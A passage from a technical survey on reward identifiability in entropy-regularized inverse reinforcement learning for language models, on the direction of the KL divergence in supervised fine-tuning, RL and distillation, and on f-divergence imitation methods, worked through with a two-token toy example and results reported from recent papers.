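A known reward for one action at every prefix removes the free soft values. More generally, van der Laan and colleagues prove that knowing the average reward of some fixed policy at each state leaves exactly one reward in the set. Economists often have a natural assumption to make, such as a value of zero for an option outside the market they are studying. The closest equivalent in text is the end-of-sequence token, but writers may care a great deal about where they stop. The data can't show whether such an assumption is true. In the example, the assumptions that A always earns 0 and that B always earns 0 contradict each other, yet both fit the policy perfectly. Ratings of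 continuations sampled at each prefix could supply the averages instead, though people would have to rate unfinished text.

A simpler restriction is to assume that only finished responses earn reward, which suits cases where people judge the text as a whole. This leaves one free constant per prompt. In the example, it recovers the original reward of ln 4 for AB, up to that constant.

A reward built from a few features can vary in fewer ways. For weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the data cannot distinguish two sets of weights exactly when their rewards differ only by potential shaping, ignoring steps the policy never takes. Suppose the reward gives one weight to each A and another to each B. All responses in the example have two tokens, so raising both weights equally adds the same constant to every response's reward, and the data determine only the difference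 between the weights. If writers could stop at any length, raising both weights would make longer responses more likely, so the data would determine both.

### Two environments

Watching the same agent in two different environments can separate immediate from future reward. Suppose that two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, or that the same token leads them to different prefixes, $s'_1$ and $s'_2$. When transitions are deterministic, subtracting one agent's log-probabilities from the other's cancels the reward:

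$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)} = \gamma_1V_1(s'_1) - \gamma_2V_2(s'_2) - V_1(s) + V_2(s).$$

The left-hand side is observable, and the right-hand side is linear in the unknown soft values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a single constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of potentials. The reward cannot be identified if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

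In the example, a writer who cared only about the immediate token would begin with A with probability 0.5 if A always earns 0, 0.615 if the rewards are the log ratios, and 0.8 if B always earns 0. Observing this writer alongside the original one would therefore rule out two of the three reward functions. The filter would also distinguish them, provided that the rewards belong to the chosen tokens.

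The environments have to differ substantially. If the filter rewrote only 1% of opening As, the probabilities of choosing A would be 0.614, 0.615 and 0.618, and distinguishing the first two would take hundreds of thousands of responses. Cao and colleagues similarly note that their linear equations can have a unique solution but still be so sensitive that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

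Observing behaviour in two very different environments still does not determine the constant for each prompt if neither environment leads back to the prompt. A potential that is nonzero only at the prompt adds the same amount to the reward of every opening token, whatever the discount factor or the later transitions. Cao and colleagues use this argument to show that an agent's behaviour does not determine its reward up to a single overall constant if the agent never returns to its starting state. This applies to the token tree, where no prefix recurs.

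Comparing rewards across prompts requires choices between prompts. A person could compare a response to one prompt with a response to another, or a model could choose which of two questions to answer. If these choices follow the Boltzmann rule with a known temperature, their frequencies determine the difference between the two prompts' constants. With a thousand prompts, comparing 999 pairs that link them all would leave one unknown constant for the whole set. Ordinary demonstrations do not contain these choices, because the user has already chosen the prompt.

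### Does a minimum-norm rule give the true reward?

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) claim in *LC-ERD* that the ambiguity disappears in language models. Their method computes a reward from a model's own logits and uses it to train the model further. In the appendix, they accept that two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by a potential, but argue that the softmax fixes this potential by normalizing over the vocabulary at every step. They conclude that the recovered reward is the "unique" one with the smallest norm.

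Normalization does not fix the potential, because it leaves the common level of the logits free. Chen and colleagues compute a token's reward by subtracting the next soft value from its logit. With β = 1 and no discounting, adding 5 to both logits after an opening A lowers the reward for the opening A by 5 and raises the reward for either token after it by 5, while the policy stays the same. Training does not remove this freedom. In their gradient formula, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is proportional to the model's probability for the token minus its frequency in the data. These slopes add up to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss does not change when all the logits at a prefix rise or fall by the same amount. Their common level depends on the network's starting point and architecture.

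The appendix also does not minimize a norm. In the example, the reward with the smallest sum of squares over the six token rewards gives 0.231 to an opening A, −0.231 to an opening B, −0.578 to A after A, 0.809 to B after A and −0.116 to either token after B. Its sum of squares is 1.121, compared with 1.172 for the log ratios and 1.922 for the original reward. Minimizing the norm therefore selects a single reward, but not the one that produced the policy, which gave ln 4 to AB and zero to everything else. Weighting each token by how often the policy generates it would select another reward. A small norm is not evidence that a writer had a weak preference about every token.

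The method itself relies on the reward not being unique, which the appendix rules out. Chen and colleagues first compute a reward from the logits, then add a potential based on the soft value and on the model's KL divergence from a consensus of its successful answers. For a fixed potential, the new reward has the same optimal policy as the original, though it can speed up learning. Their 72-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 46.2% to 65.2% on the MATH benchmark, but reached only 58.4% without the potential. These results support the potential as a training signal but have no bearing on whether the reward is unique.

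*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a least-squares rule, but presents it as a choice. Because behaviour in one environment only partly determines the reward, the paper selects the least-squares reward among those consistent with the behaviour and proves how accurately a finite sample can recover it.

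## Choosing the direction of the KL divergence

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and KL-regularized reinforcement learning both minimize a KL divergence between the model and a target distribution, but in opposite directions. They can therefore produce different models, with different implicit rewards, even when the target is the same.

### Two projections

Apart from constants, the SFT loss is the forward KL from the writers' responses to the model, and the reinforcement learning objective is −β times the reverse KL from the model to the closed-form optimum $\pi^*$. Optimizing either one means finding the member of a class that is closest to a target, which mathematicians call a projection.

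If the demonstrations follow $\pi^*$, both methods have the same target, and they have the same optimum if the model class contains that target. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin et al., 2026) proves that the two divergences also nearly agree close to the target. For example, if the target gives a token probability 0.2 and the model gives it 0.25, the forward KL is 0.0070 and the reverse KL is 0.0074. This result doesn't apply if every model in the class is far from the target.

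### Weighted supervised fine-tuning

Real demonstrations seldom follow $\pi^*$, but we can weight samples from the reference model so that they do. Give each sampled response a weight of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and minimize the weighted log loss. Because $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} = Z\,\pi^*(y)$, the loss is

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(y) = -Z\sum_y\pi^*(y)\log\pi_\theta(y) = Z\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_\theta) + H(\pi^*)\right].$$

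Neither $Z$ nor the entropy $H(\pi^*)$ depends on the model, so weighted SFT is a forward KL projection of the reinforcement learning optimum. Fan gives this proof, as do Mu and colleagues. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds the converse, that if the samples come from the reference model, no other weights have this target, apart from a constant factor for each prompt. Dividing the weights by $Z$ fixes that factor and stops prompts with a large $Z$ from dominating the loss.

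Suppose we draw 100 responses from the example's reference model and get exactly the expected proportions. With the earlier reward of ln 4 for AB and β = 1, AB gets a weight of 4.

| Response | Samples | Weight | Weighted count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.308 |
| AB | 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.308 |
| BA | 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.192 |
| BB | 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.192 |

The weighted counts are the 130 demonstrations that we used earlier to fit a reward, and the shares are the reinforcement learning optimum.

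The weights make the fit noisier, because a large part of the total rests on ten samples. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 130²/250, or about 68, so the 100 weighted samples are worth about 68 drawn directly from $\pi^*$. Lowering the temperature makes this worse:

| β | Weight of AB | Optimal probability of AB | Effective size of 100 samples |
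|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.182 | 93 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.308 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.640 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 256 | 0.966 | 11 |

Shu and colleagues recommend several rounds at a moderate temperature, each sampling from the model the previous round produced. In theory, two rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In the example, AB is more common after the first round, so the second round's 100 samples have an effective size of 66. Using all 200 samples in one round at β = 0.5 would give an effective size of only 47.

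Weighting the samples cannot help if the useful response is not among them. With eight samples per prompt, the number Shu and colleagues used for grade-school mathematics, the example's reference model would miss AB 43% of the time. Every weight would then be 1, and the model would train on its own ordinary output. Shu and colleagues prove that any policy limited to the stored responses falls short of the best score by at least $\beta\log(1/m)$, where $m$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ gives to those responses. If the samples contain everything except AB, the shortfall is 0.368, and the best such policy scores −0.105, worse than the untrained reference model's 0.139. A real network shares parameters across prompts, so it might still learn to produce AB from other prompts, but more training on the same samples won't add it.

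The weights have to match the sampler. If we use the reward itself as the weight, AB gets ln 4 and every other response gets zero, so the fitted model always writes AB and scores −0.916. If we use the exponential weights but sample all four responses equally often, the fitted model writes AB with probability 0.571 instead of 0.308. To correct this, we would multiply each weight by the reference model's probability for the response and divide it by the sampler's probability.

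Shu and colleagues compared exponential weights with raw reward weights by training Qwen3-8B on samples from the same reference model. Exponential weights reached 90.67% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 61.96% on the harder MATH set, while raw reward weights reached 89.23% and 58.36%. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO reached 90.01% and 61.37%, but took 45 hours on GSM8K and 56 on MATH, compared with 7 and 14 for weighted SFT. These are single runs, so the small lead of exponential weights over GRPO is weak evidence of a real difference, and similar accuracy does not establish that the two methods reached the same policy.

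Mu and colleagues apply the same weights to conversations in which the model retries after a fixed message such as "Incorrect, please try again". Because the message never varies, the transitions are deterministic and the proof covers the whole transcript. But their algorithm trains only on the last answer, because weighting the whole transcript would also reinforce the wrong attempts before a success. They describe this as an approximation.

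### When no model in the class fits

In the earlier example of a limited class, minimizing forward and reverse KL gave nearly the same model, but the two can give very different models. Suppose the target gives AA and BB a probability of 0.49 each and AB and BA 0.01 each, and the model has to choose its two tokens independently. Let $p$ be the model's probability of writing A, which is the same at both positions for either projection.

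Forward KL matches the frequency of each token. A makes up half of the target's tokens at each position, so $p = 0.5$. Reverse KL is lowest where

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (2p-1)\log 49,$$

which gives $p$ = 0.976 or its mirror image, 0.024. The equation also holds at $p = 0.5$, but there the reverse KL is at a peak.

| Response | Target | Forward KL fit | Reverse KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
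| AB | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| BA | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| BB | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

The forward fit produces both good responses, but half of its output is AB or BA, which the target almost never produces. The reverse fit produces a good response 95% of the time, but almost never BB. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls the first behaviour mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, and traces the distinction to Minka (2005). The standard illustration, which *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) reproduces, fits a single-peaked model to a target with two peaks.

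This target is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a reward of ln 49 (3.892) for AA and BB, if the reference model writes all four responses equally often and β = 1. The best policy of any kind scores 3.219. Reinforcement learning within the class can reach 2.550, although it needs sampling noise to move it away from $p = 0.5$, where the gradient is zero. Weighted SFT stays at $p = 0.5$, which is the reference model, and scores 1.946, even with the correct weights and unlimited samples.

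Reverse KL favours one of AA and BB over the other only when the target is sharp enough. If AA and BB are each less than $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as probable as AB and BA, both directions give $p = 0.5$. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that, in general, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL as the target approaches a flat distribution, so the fitted model has higher entropy than its target. But in the paper's language-model experiments, reverse KL did not raise entropy on average.

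A language model conditions each token on all the previous ones, so its limits come from its size and training, not from an assumption that tokens are independent. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much the direction of the KL divergence matters in practice.

### SFT as a policy gradient

The two methods are also related through their gradients. To write SFT as a policy gradient, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, take a reward of 1 for a response identical to the demonstration $y^*$ and 0 for anything else, and give each sample an importance weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y)$:

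$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \pi_\theta(y^*)\,\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y^*)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*) = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*).$$

The right-hand side is the direction in which SFT moves the model. If the demonstration is AB and the model writes AB one time in ten, each success is weighted by ten. The two gradients are equal on average, but nobody could train this way, because a 200-token demonstration whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 would appear about once in $10^{31}$ samples.

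The $1/\pi$ weight doesn't make SFT's gradients explode on unfamiliar tokens, contrary to what Gan and colleagues conclude. SFT never samples from the model, and the weight cancels against the sampling probability in the formula. For a single token, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to each logit is the model's probability minus the target's, which is always between −1 and 1. Gan and colleagues' remedy multiplies the update for any token below a probability threshold by the token's probability, which slows learning on the tokens the model finds unlikely.

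Removing the remedy made training more volatile, but the method also differs from SFT in other ways. For each prompt, it trains on one demonstration, three responses from a larger model and four from the model being trained, each scored relative to the group. Because of these differences, its higher score on MATH (70.50% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 60.66% for SFT) does not show that the weight was the problem with SFT.

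Without the importance weight, the same policy gradient maximizes $\pi_\theta(y^*)$ instead of $\log\pi_\theta(y^*)$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this comparison to tasks in which many responses can be correct. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer maximizes the average of $p$, whereas maximum likelihood would maximize the average of $\log p$. The logarithm expands as

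$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k} = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \ldots$$

The first term has the same gradient as $p$, so expected reward is a first-order approximation of the log-likelihood. The approximation is good for prompts that the model nearly always gets right and poor for hard ones. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1/p$ times the gradient of $p$, so log-likelihood gives a prompt with a 1% success rate a weight of 100 and one with a 50% success rate a weight of 2, while expected reward gives both a weight of 1.

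The paper also proves that the gradient of $\log p$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's correct responses, so each step is SFT on correct answers freshly sampled from the model. To estimate this gradient, one averages over the sampled correct responses, whereas the standard estimator divides the same sum by the total number of samples. With a limited number of samples, the result lies between the two objectives. At eight samples per prompt, the weights are 7.7 for the 1% prompt and 1.99 for the 50% prompt.

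In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) places both objectives in a family with weight $p^{-\gamma}$, where γ = 0 gives expected reward and γ = 1 gives likelihood, and argues mathematically that the best γ need not be 1. Giving hard prompts more weight also amplifies the noise from their few successes, and the extra weight is wasted if training can barely improve the model on those prompts.

Filtering a fixed data set once and training on what remains gives a similar result without repeated sampling. Filtering gives each response a weight of 1 or 0, so SFT fits the distribution of the original data restricted to responses that pass. That distribution is the KL-regularized optimum, in the limit as β approaches zero, when the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The reference model is whatever produced the unfiltered data, which may be a group of people rather than the model being trained. Qin and Springenberg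 state this connection in the title of their 2025 paper, *Supervised fine tuning on curated data is reinforcement learning (and can be improved)*.

### Separating direction from prefixes

Developers also face the choice of direction in distillation, where they train a small model (the student) to match the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Write $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student. The KL divergence between whole responses is a sum over tokens:

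$$\mathrm{KL}(T,S) = \sum_t\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim T}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(T(\cdot\mid s_t),S(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(S,T) = \sum_t\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim S}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(S(\cdot\mid s_t),T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

Forward KL compares the models on prefixes that the teacher wrote, and reverse KL on prefixes that the student wrote. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, point out that we can choose the prefixes and the direction separately. They prove that at a fixed prefix, forward KL has the same gradient as SFT with the teacher's full set of probabilities as the label. The gradient of reverse KL is a policy gradient with a reward of $\log T - \log S$ for each token.

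To compare the four combinations, let the teacher be the example's reference model, which begins with A 50% of the time and follows it with another A 80% of the time. The student begins with A 10% of the time and follows it with A or B equally often. The last column shows how much the student's error after an opening A adds to each loss.

| Prefixes | Direction | Related method | Loss from the error after A |
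|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Forward | SFT on the teacher's responses | 0.096 |
| Student's | Forward | DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches | 0.019 |
| Teacher's | Reverse | Offline reinforcement learning | 0.112 |
| Student's | Reverse | On-policy distillation | 0.022 |

The source of the prefixes matters more here than the direction of the KL divergence. The student rarely writes A first, so the error rarely shows up on its own prefixes. All four losses are zero if the student matches the teacher at every prefix.

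On-policy distillation is closely related to KL-regularized reinforcement learning because any teacher is the KL-regularized optimum for its own implicit reward. Training a student on that reward with the same KL penalty therefore minimizes the reverse KL to the teacher. The identity between the two methods' gradients is narrower, because it treats the prefix as fixed and gives a token no credit for the tokens that follow it.

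*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity without a larger teacher. The model attempts a problem, then rereads its attempt with feedback, such as an error message, in its prompt. The difference between each token's log-probabilities with and without the feedback determines whether training makes that token more or less likely. On competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B trained this way reached 48.8%, against 41.2% with GRPO. Training used a symmetric divergence instead of reverse KL for stability, so the result is better evidence for the token-level signal than for the direction of the KL divergence.

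Zhao and colleagues tested all four combinations. They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base for 1,000 steps with Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on either the first 128 tokens of each response or up to 4,096. They measured performance on four sets of mathematics problems using Avg@k, the average accuracy over k attempts at each problem, and Pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

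Reverse KL raised Avg@k by 2.45 points on average, with gains of 3.68 points in the short setting and 1.21 in the long one. It did not consistently raise Pass@k, and it lowered Pass@k in the long setting. The student became more reliable on what it could do but less varied, like the two-token model that drops BB. In the long setting, its entropy fell almost to zero and its answers grew much longer. With the 4B teacher and the student's own prefixes, the average answer to a GSM8K problem grew from 582 tokens under forward KL to 8,166 under reverse KL, close to the limit of 8,192.

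The loss of variety mattered when Zhao and colleagues continued training with GRPO, which can learn only from answers the model produces. After long distillation from the 4B teacher on the student's own prefixes, the reverse KL model's accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH fell from about 45% to about 36% during GRPO, while the forward KL model's rose from about 40% to about 45%.

Using the student's prefixes raised Avg@k by 1.80 points on average. Nearly all of the gain came from long training, where it was 3.55 points, as one would expect if the student drifts further from the teacher's text the longer it writes. But the student has to generate new text throughout training, while the teacher's responses and probabilities can be stored and reused, so the teacher's prefixes could be the better choice for the same amount of computation.

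Zhao and colleagues also tried mixing the two directions in long training. A mixture weighted mostly toward forward KL kept most of the accuracy of reverse KL, and its entropy and answer length stayed stable. Mixtures with equal weights or more weight on reverse KL still produced overlong answers.

### Learning something new

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that forward KL worked much better than reverse KL. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 400 questions about news from after its training data ended. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student with the correct answer in its prompt, and the prefixes came from the correct answers. To test whether the model had learned the facts and not just the wording, they trained on paraphrased questions and tested on the originals. Accuracy rose from 1.5% to 38% with forward KL and to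 11% with reverse KL. On a tool-use task, the score rose from 34% to 66.3% with forward KL and to 55.7% with reverse KL.

One likely reason is that the student almost never produces the new facts by itself. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one right and one wrong, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it $q$. Forward KL pushes up the student's logit for the right token with a strength of $0.9 - q$, while reverse KL pushes it up with a strength of $q(1-q)$ times the gap between the two models' log-odds.

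| Student's probability of the right token | Forward KL push | Reverse KL push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.067 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.0011 |

Reverse KL averages over the tokens that the student would write, so its gradient is stronger when the student already gives the right answer a moderate probability and very weak when it gives the answer almost none. Optimizers rescale gradients, so these numbers don't translate directly into learning speed, but they fit both sets of results. A model pretrained on a lot of mathematics presumably gives most steps of a solution a reasonable probability, but it hasn't seen recent news. In Zhu and colleagues' work, the gap between the directions was also smaller on the task that the model could already partly do.

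Training on the student's own prefixes works poorly for the same reason. When Zhu and colleagues combined forward KL with text the student generated, accuracy on the news questions was only 10.25%, because a student that doesn't know the answer rarely writes the words the teacher could reinforce. Ordinary SFT on the correct answers reached 36.75%, so most of the benefit came from supplying the answers and using the forward direction, and little from the teacher's softer probabilities.

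The kind of prefix matters less to the choice of direction. Zhao and colleagues found that reverse KL did better on average with both the teacher's and the student's prefixes, so fixed prefixes alone would not explain why it lost in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues also sampled their test answers at a temperature of 0.6, which favors a model that gives less probability to bad tokens. Zhu and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removes that advantage and may be part of the reason forward KL won even on tool use.

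## Matching distributions with other divergences

The KL divergence is one of many ways to measure how far a model is from its demonstrators. Robotics researchers have built imitation methods on a family of such measures, and three papers use them to derive supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Each paper starts from a different assumption about the divergence, but all three derivations yield SFT only when the divergence becomes a requirement to match the demonstrators exactly.

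### Occupancy measures

These methods compare the occupancy measures of the model and the demonstrators. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is how often a policy $\pi$ visits prefix $s$ and then writes token $a$. A response passes through any given prefix at most once, so on the token tree this is the probability that a response begins with $s$ followed by $a$. If the demonstrators are the writers of the 130 responses in the earlier example and the model is the original reference model, the occupancy of B after A is 0.308 for the demonstrators and 0.1 for the model, because these are the probabilities with which they write AB.

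Comparing occupancies gives a slightly different loss from comparing whole responses, even with the same divergence. The log of a token's occupancy is the sum of the log-probabilities of every token up to and including it, so adding this up over a response counts early tokens repeatedly. Sun shows that minimizing the forward KL between occupancies is therefore SFT with more weight on early tokens. For the response AB, the first token counts twice, so the loss is 2 × 0.693 + 1.609 = 2.996, compared with 2.303 for SFT. The two losses have the same optimum over all policies.

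### f-divergences and their conjugates

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, use the general definition of an f-divergence. Take any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, apply it to the ratio of the two occupancies, and average over the demonstrators $E$:

$$D_f(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,f\!\left(\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\right).$$

We can't compute this directly, because we have the demonstrators' text but not their probabilities. The convex conjugate of $f$ gets around the problem. It is defined as

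$$f^*(t)=\max_u\{ut-f(u)\},\qquad\text{and in return}\qquad f(u)=\max_t\{tu-f^*(t)\}.$$

The second equation describes a convex curve by its tangent lines, where $t$ is a line's slope and $-f^*(t)$ is its height at zero. Substituting it into the divergence cancels $\rho_E$ from the ratio and leaves

$$D_f(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)=\max_g\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[g(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f^*(g(s,a))]\right\}.$$

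Both terms are now averages over samples. Nowozin and colleagues used this formula to train image generators, with a second neural network as $g$, and showed that the original generative adversarial network (GAN) is a special case.

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | $f^*(t)$ | Range of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | $-1-\log(-t)$ | Below 0 |
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | $e^{t-1}$ | Any |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $t+t^2/4$ | Any |
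| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $t$ | −½ to ½ |

The choice of $f$ matters most when the model cannot match its target. When Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians, the best-fitting mean was 1.01 under forward KL, 1.31 under the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric divergence built from KL) and 1.58 under reverse KL.

### A reward and a policy with opposite aims

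To turn this into an imitation method, write $r=-g$ and $\varphi(r)=-f^*(-r)$, and add an entropy bonus for the policy:

$$\min_\pi\max_r\;\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\varphi(r)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r]-\beta H(\pi)\right\}.$$

The reward is chosen to give high scores to the demonstrators' tokens and low scores to the model's, while the policy is chosen to maximize that reward. For chi-squared, $\varphi(r)=r-r^2/4$, and the best reward against a fixed policy is $2(1-\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$. The table gives the best rewards against the example's reference model.

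| Token | Demonstrators' occupancy | Model's occupancy | Chi-squared reward | Total variation reward | Reverse KL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0.615 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.792 |
| Opening B | 0.385 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.262 |
| A after A | 0.308 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.262 |
| B after A | 0.308 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 0.124 |
| A or B after B, each | 0.192 | 0.25 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.262 |

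All three rewards are higher for tokens that the model writes too rarely. The total variation reward depends only on the direction of the error, while the other two also depend on its size.

If the model matched the demonstrators exactly, the chi-squared reward would be 0 for every token, while the reverse KL reward would be −1. When responses can differ in length, a reward of −1 per token encourages the model to stop early. The GAN divergence gives a reward of about +0.69 for each matched token, which encourages it to keep writing. Wulfmeier and colleagues applied generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which alternates between updating a reward network and updating the policy, to summarization. With positive rewards, the model often wrote until it hit the length limit. They note that with negative rewards it can learn to stop at once. They had to start GAIL from an SFT checkpoint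 for one family of models and found it very hard to stabilize for another.

### Removing the policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the alternation. The objective is convex in the policy's occupancy measure and concave in the reward, so we can swap the minimum and the maximum and solve for the policy first. For a fixed reward, the policy maximizes reward plus entropy, and the best possible total is the soft value of the prompt. This leaves

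$$\max_r\;\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\varphi(r)]-V(\text{prompt})\right\}.$$

The policy is gone, but computing the soft value still requires a sum over every possible continuation. Garg and colleagues remove this sum by searching over Q-functions instead of rewards. Each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')$, and its soft value at a prefix depends only on the Q-values there:

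$$\max_Q\;\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\varphi\big(Q(s,a)-V(s')\big)\big]-V(\text{prompt})\right\},\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

This is inverse soft Q-learning. In a language model the logits can serve as Q-values, so one pass over a demonstration supplies every number in the formula, and the model never has to generate text.

Garg and colleagues developed the method for control tasks. Given one demonstration of a simulated humanoid robot and practice in the simulator, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. On a simulated hopping robot, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Garg and colleagues note that the recovered reward depends on how the environment behaves, so it may not carry over to a different environment.

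### SFT as exact matching

Li and colleagues derive SFT from inverse soft Q-learning by assuming that the conjugate is linear, so that $\varphi(r)=r$, and that later tokens are not discounted. With β = 1, the objective for one demonstration is then

$$\sum_t\left[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\right]-V(s_0)=\sum_t\left[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\right]=\sum_t\log\pi_Q(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The first step cancels the soft values as before, and the second uses the definition of a Boltzmann policy. Maximizing the objective is therefore the same as minimizing the SFT loss.

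For example, suppose the logits at the prompt are 3 for both A and B, and the logits after a first token A are 0.777 for A and −0.609 for B. The soft values are then 3.693 at the prompt and 1 after A. The demonstration AB has token rewards of 3 − 1 = 2 and −0.609, which add up to 1.391. Subtracting the soft value at the prompt gives −2.303, which is minus the SFT loss for AB under the reference model.

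The cancellation would still hold with discounting, as long as we also discount the tokens in the average. The result would be a likelihood that gives less weight to later tokens. With a discount factor of 0.99, the hundredth token after the first would have a weight of 0.37.

The proof is correct, and its result is the same equation that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gave earlier, with Q-values in place of rewards. But the corresponding divergence is unusual. Recovering $f$ from the conjugate $f^*(t)=t$ gives

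$$f(u)=\max_t\{tu-t\}=\max_t\;t(u-1),$$

which is zero when $u=1$ and infinite otherwise. This function does not measure distance at all. A policy that matches the demonstrators exactly has a divergence of zero, and every other policy has an infinite one. In the example, giving AB a reward of $c$ against the reference model adds $0.208c$ to the objective, and nothing limits $c$.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) describes this case in general terms. Without a penalty on the reward, inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of a problem that requires the policy to match the demonstrators' occupancy measure, and the reward is the Lagrange multiplier for that requirement.

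This view is of little use for comparing models that cannot match the demonstrators, because it puts them all infinitely far away. SFT still ranks them by forward KL. The likelihood stays finite because inverse soft Q-learning fixes the reward first and then finds the best policy for it. The result is infinite only in the opposite order, when we fix an imperfect policy and then search over all rewards.

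### Likelihood plus a temporal-difference penalty

Wulfmeier and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, which does measure distance. Its $\varphi(r)=r-r^2/4$ has the same linear term as before, so likelihood appears again, along with a penalty on squared rewards. Dividing by β and writing $v=V/\beta$, they get a loss for each token of

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\left(\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-v(s')\right)^2.$$

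The expression in brackets is the token's implicit reward divided by β. Reinforcement learning researchers call this expression a temporal-difference term because it compares the value estimates before and after a step. λ is the weight of the entropy bonus, with a factor of ¼ absorbed into it.

Setting λ to zero leaves the SFT loss. In the original problem, this corresponds to making the entropy bonus negligible compared with the divergence, which has the same effect as an infinite penalty on any mismatch. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore recover SFT in the same limit as Li and colleagues.

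When λ is positive, the loss depends on the common level of the logits at each prefix, which does not affect the SFT loss. Suppose the example's model already has the demonstrators' probabilities. If every soft value is zero, the squared terms average 0.977 per response. Adjusting only the levels, which leaves every probability unchanged, reduces this to 0.026. At the best levels, $v$ at the prompt is 1.359, exactly the entropy of the demonstrators' responses. The squared term therefore trains the model to estimate how uncertain the rest of the response is, which plain next-token training does not do explicitly.

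The squared term also changes the best policy, moving it away from the demonstrators and towards higher entropy:

| λ | Probability that the optimal policy begins with A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.615 |
| 0.25 | 0.593 |
| 1 | 0.559 |

In principle, the penalty doesn't prevent memorization. Suppose that each prompt has only one demonstration. The loss can't go below zero, and it reaches zero only when the model gives that demonstration a probability of one and all the soft values are zero. Plain SFT has the same optimum. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the penalty greatly reduced overfitting on small subsets of a news summarization data set. Since the optimum is the same, the reduction must come from how the network gets towards it or how the network generalizes.

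### Total variation and its bounded reward

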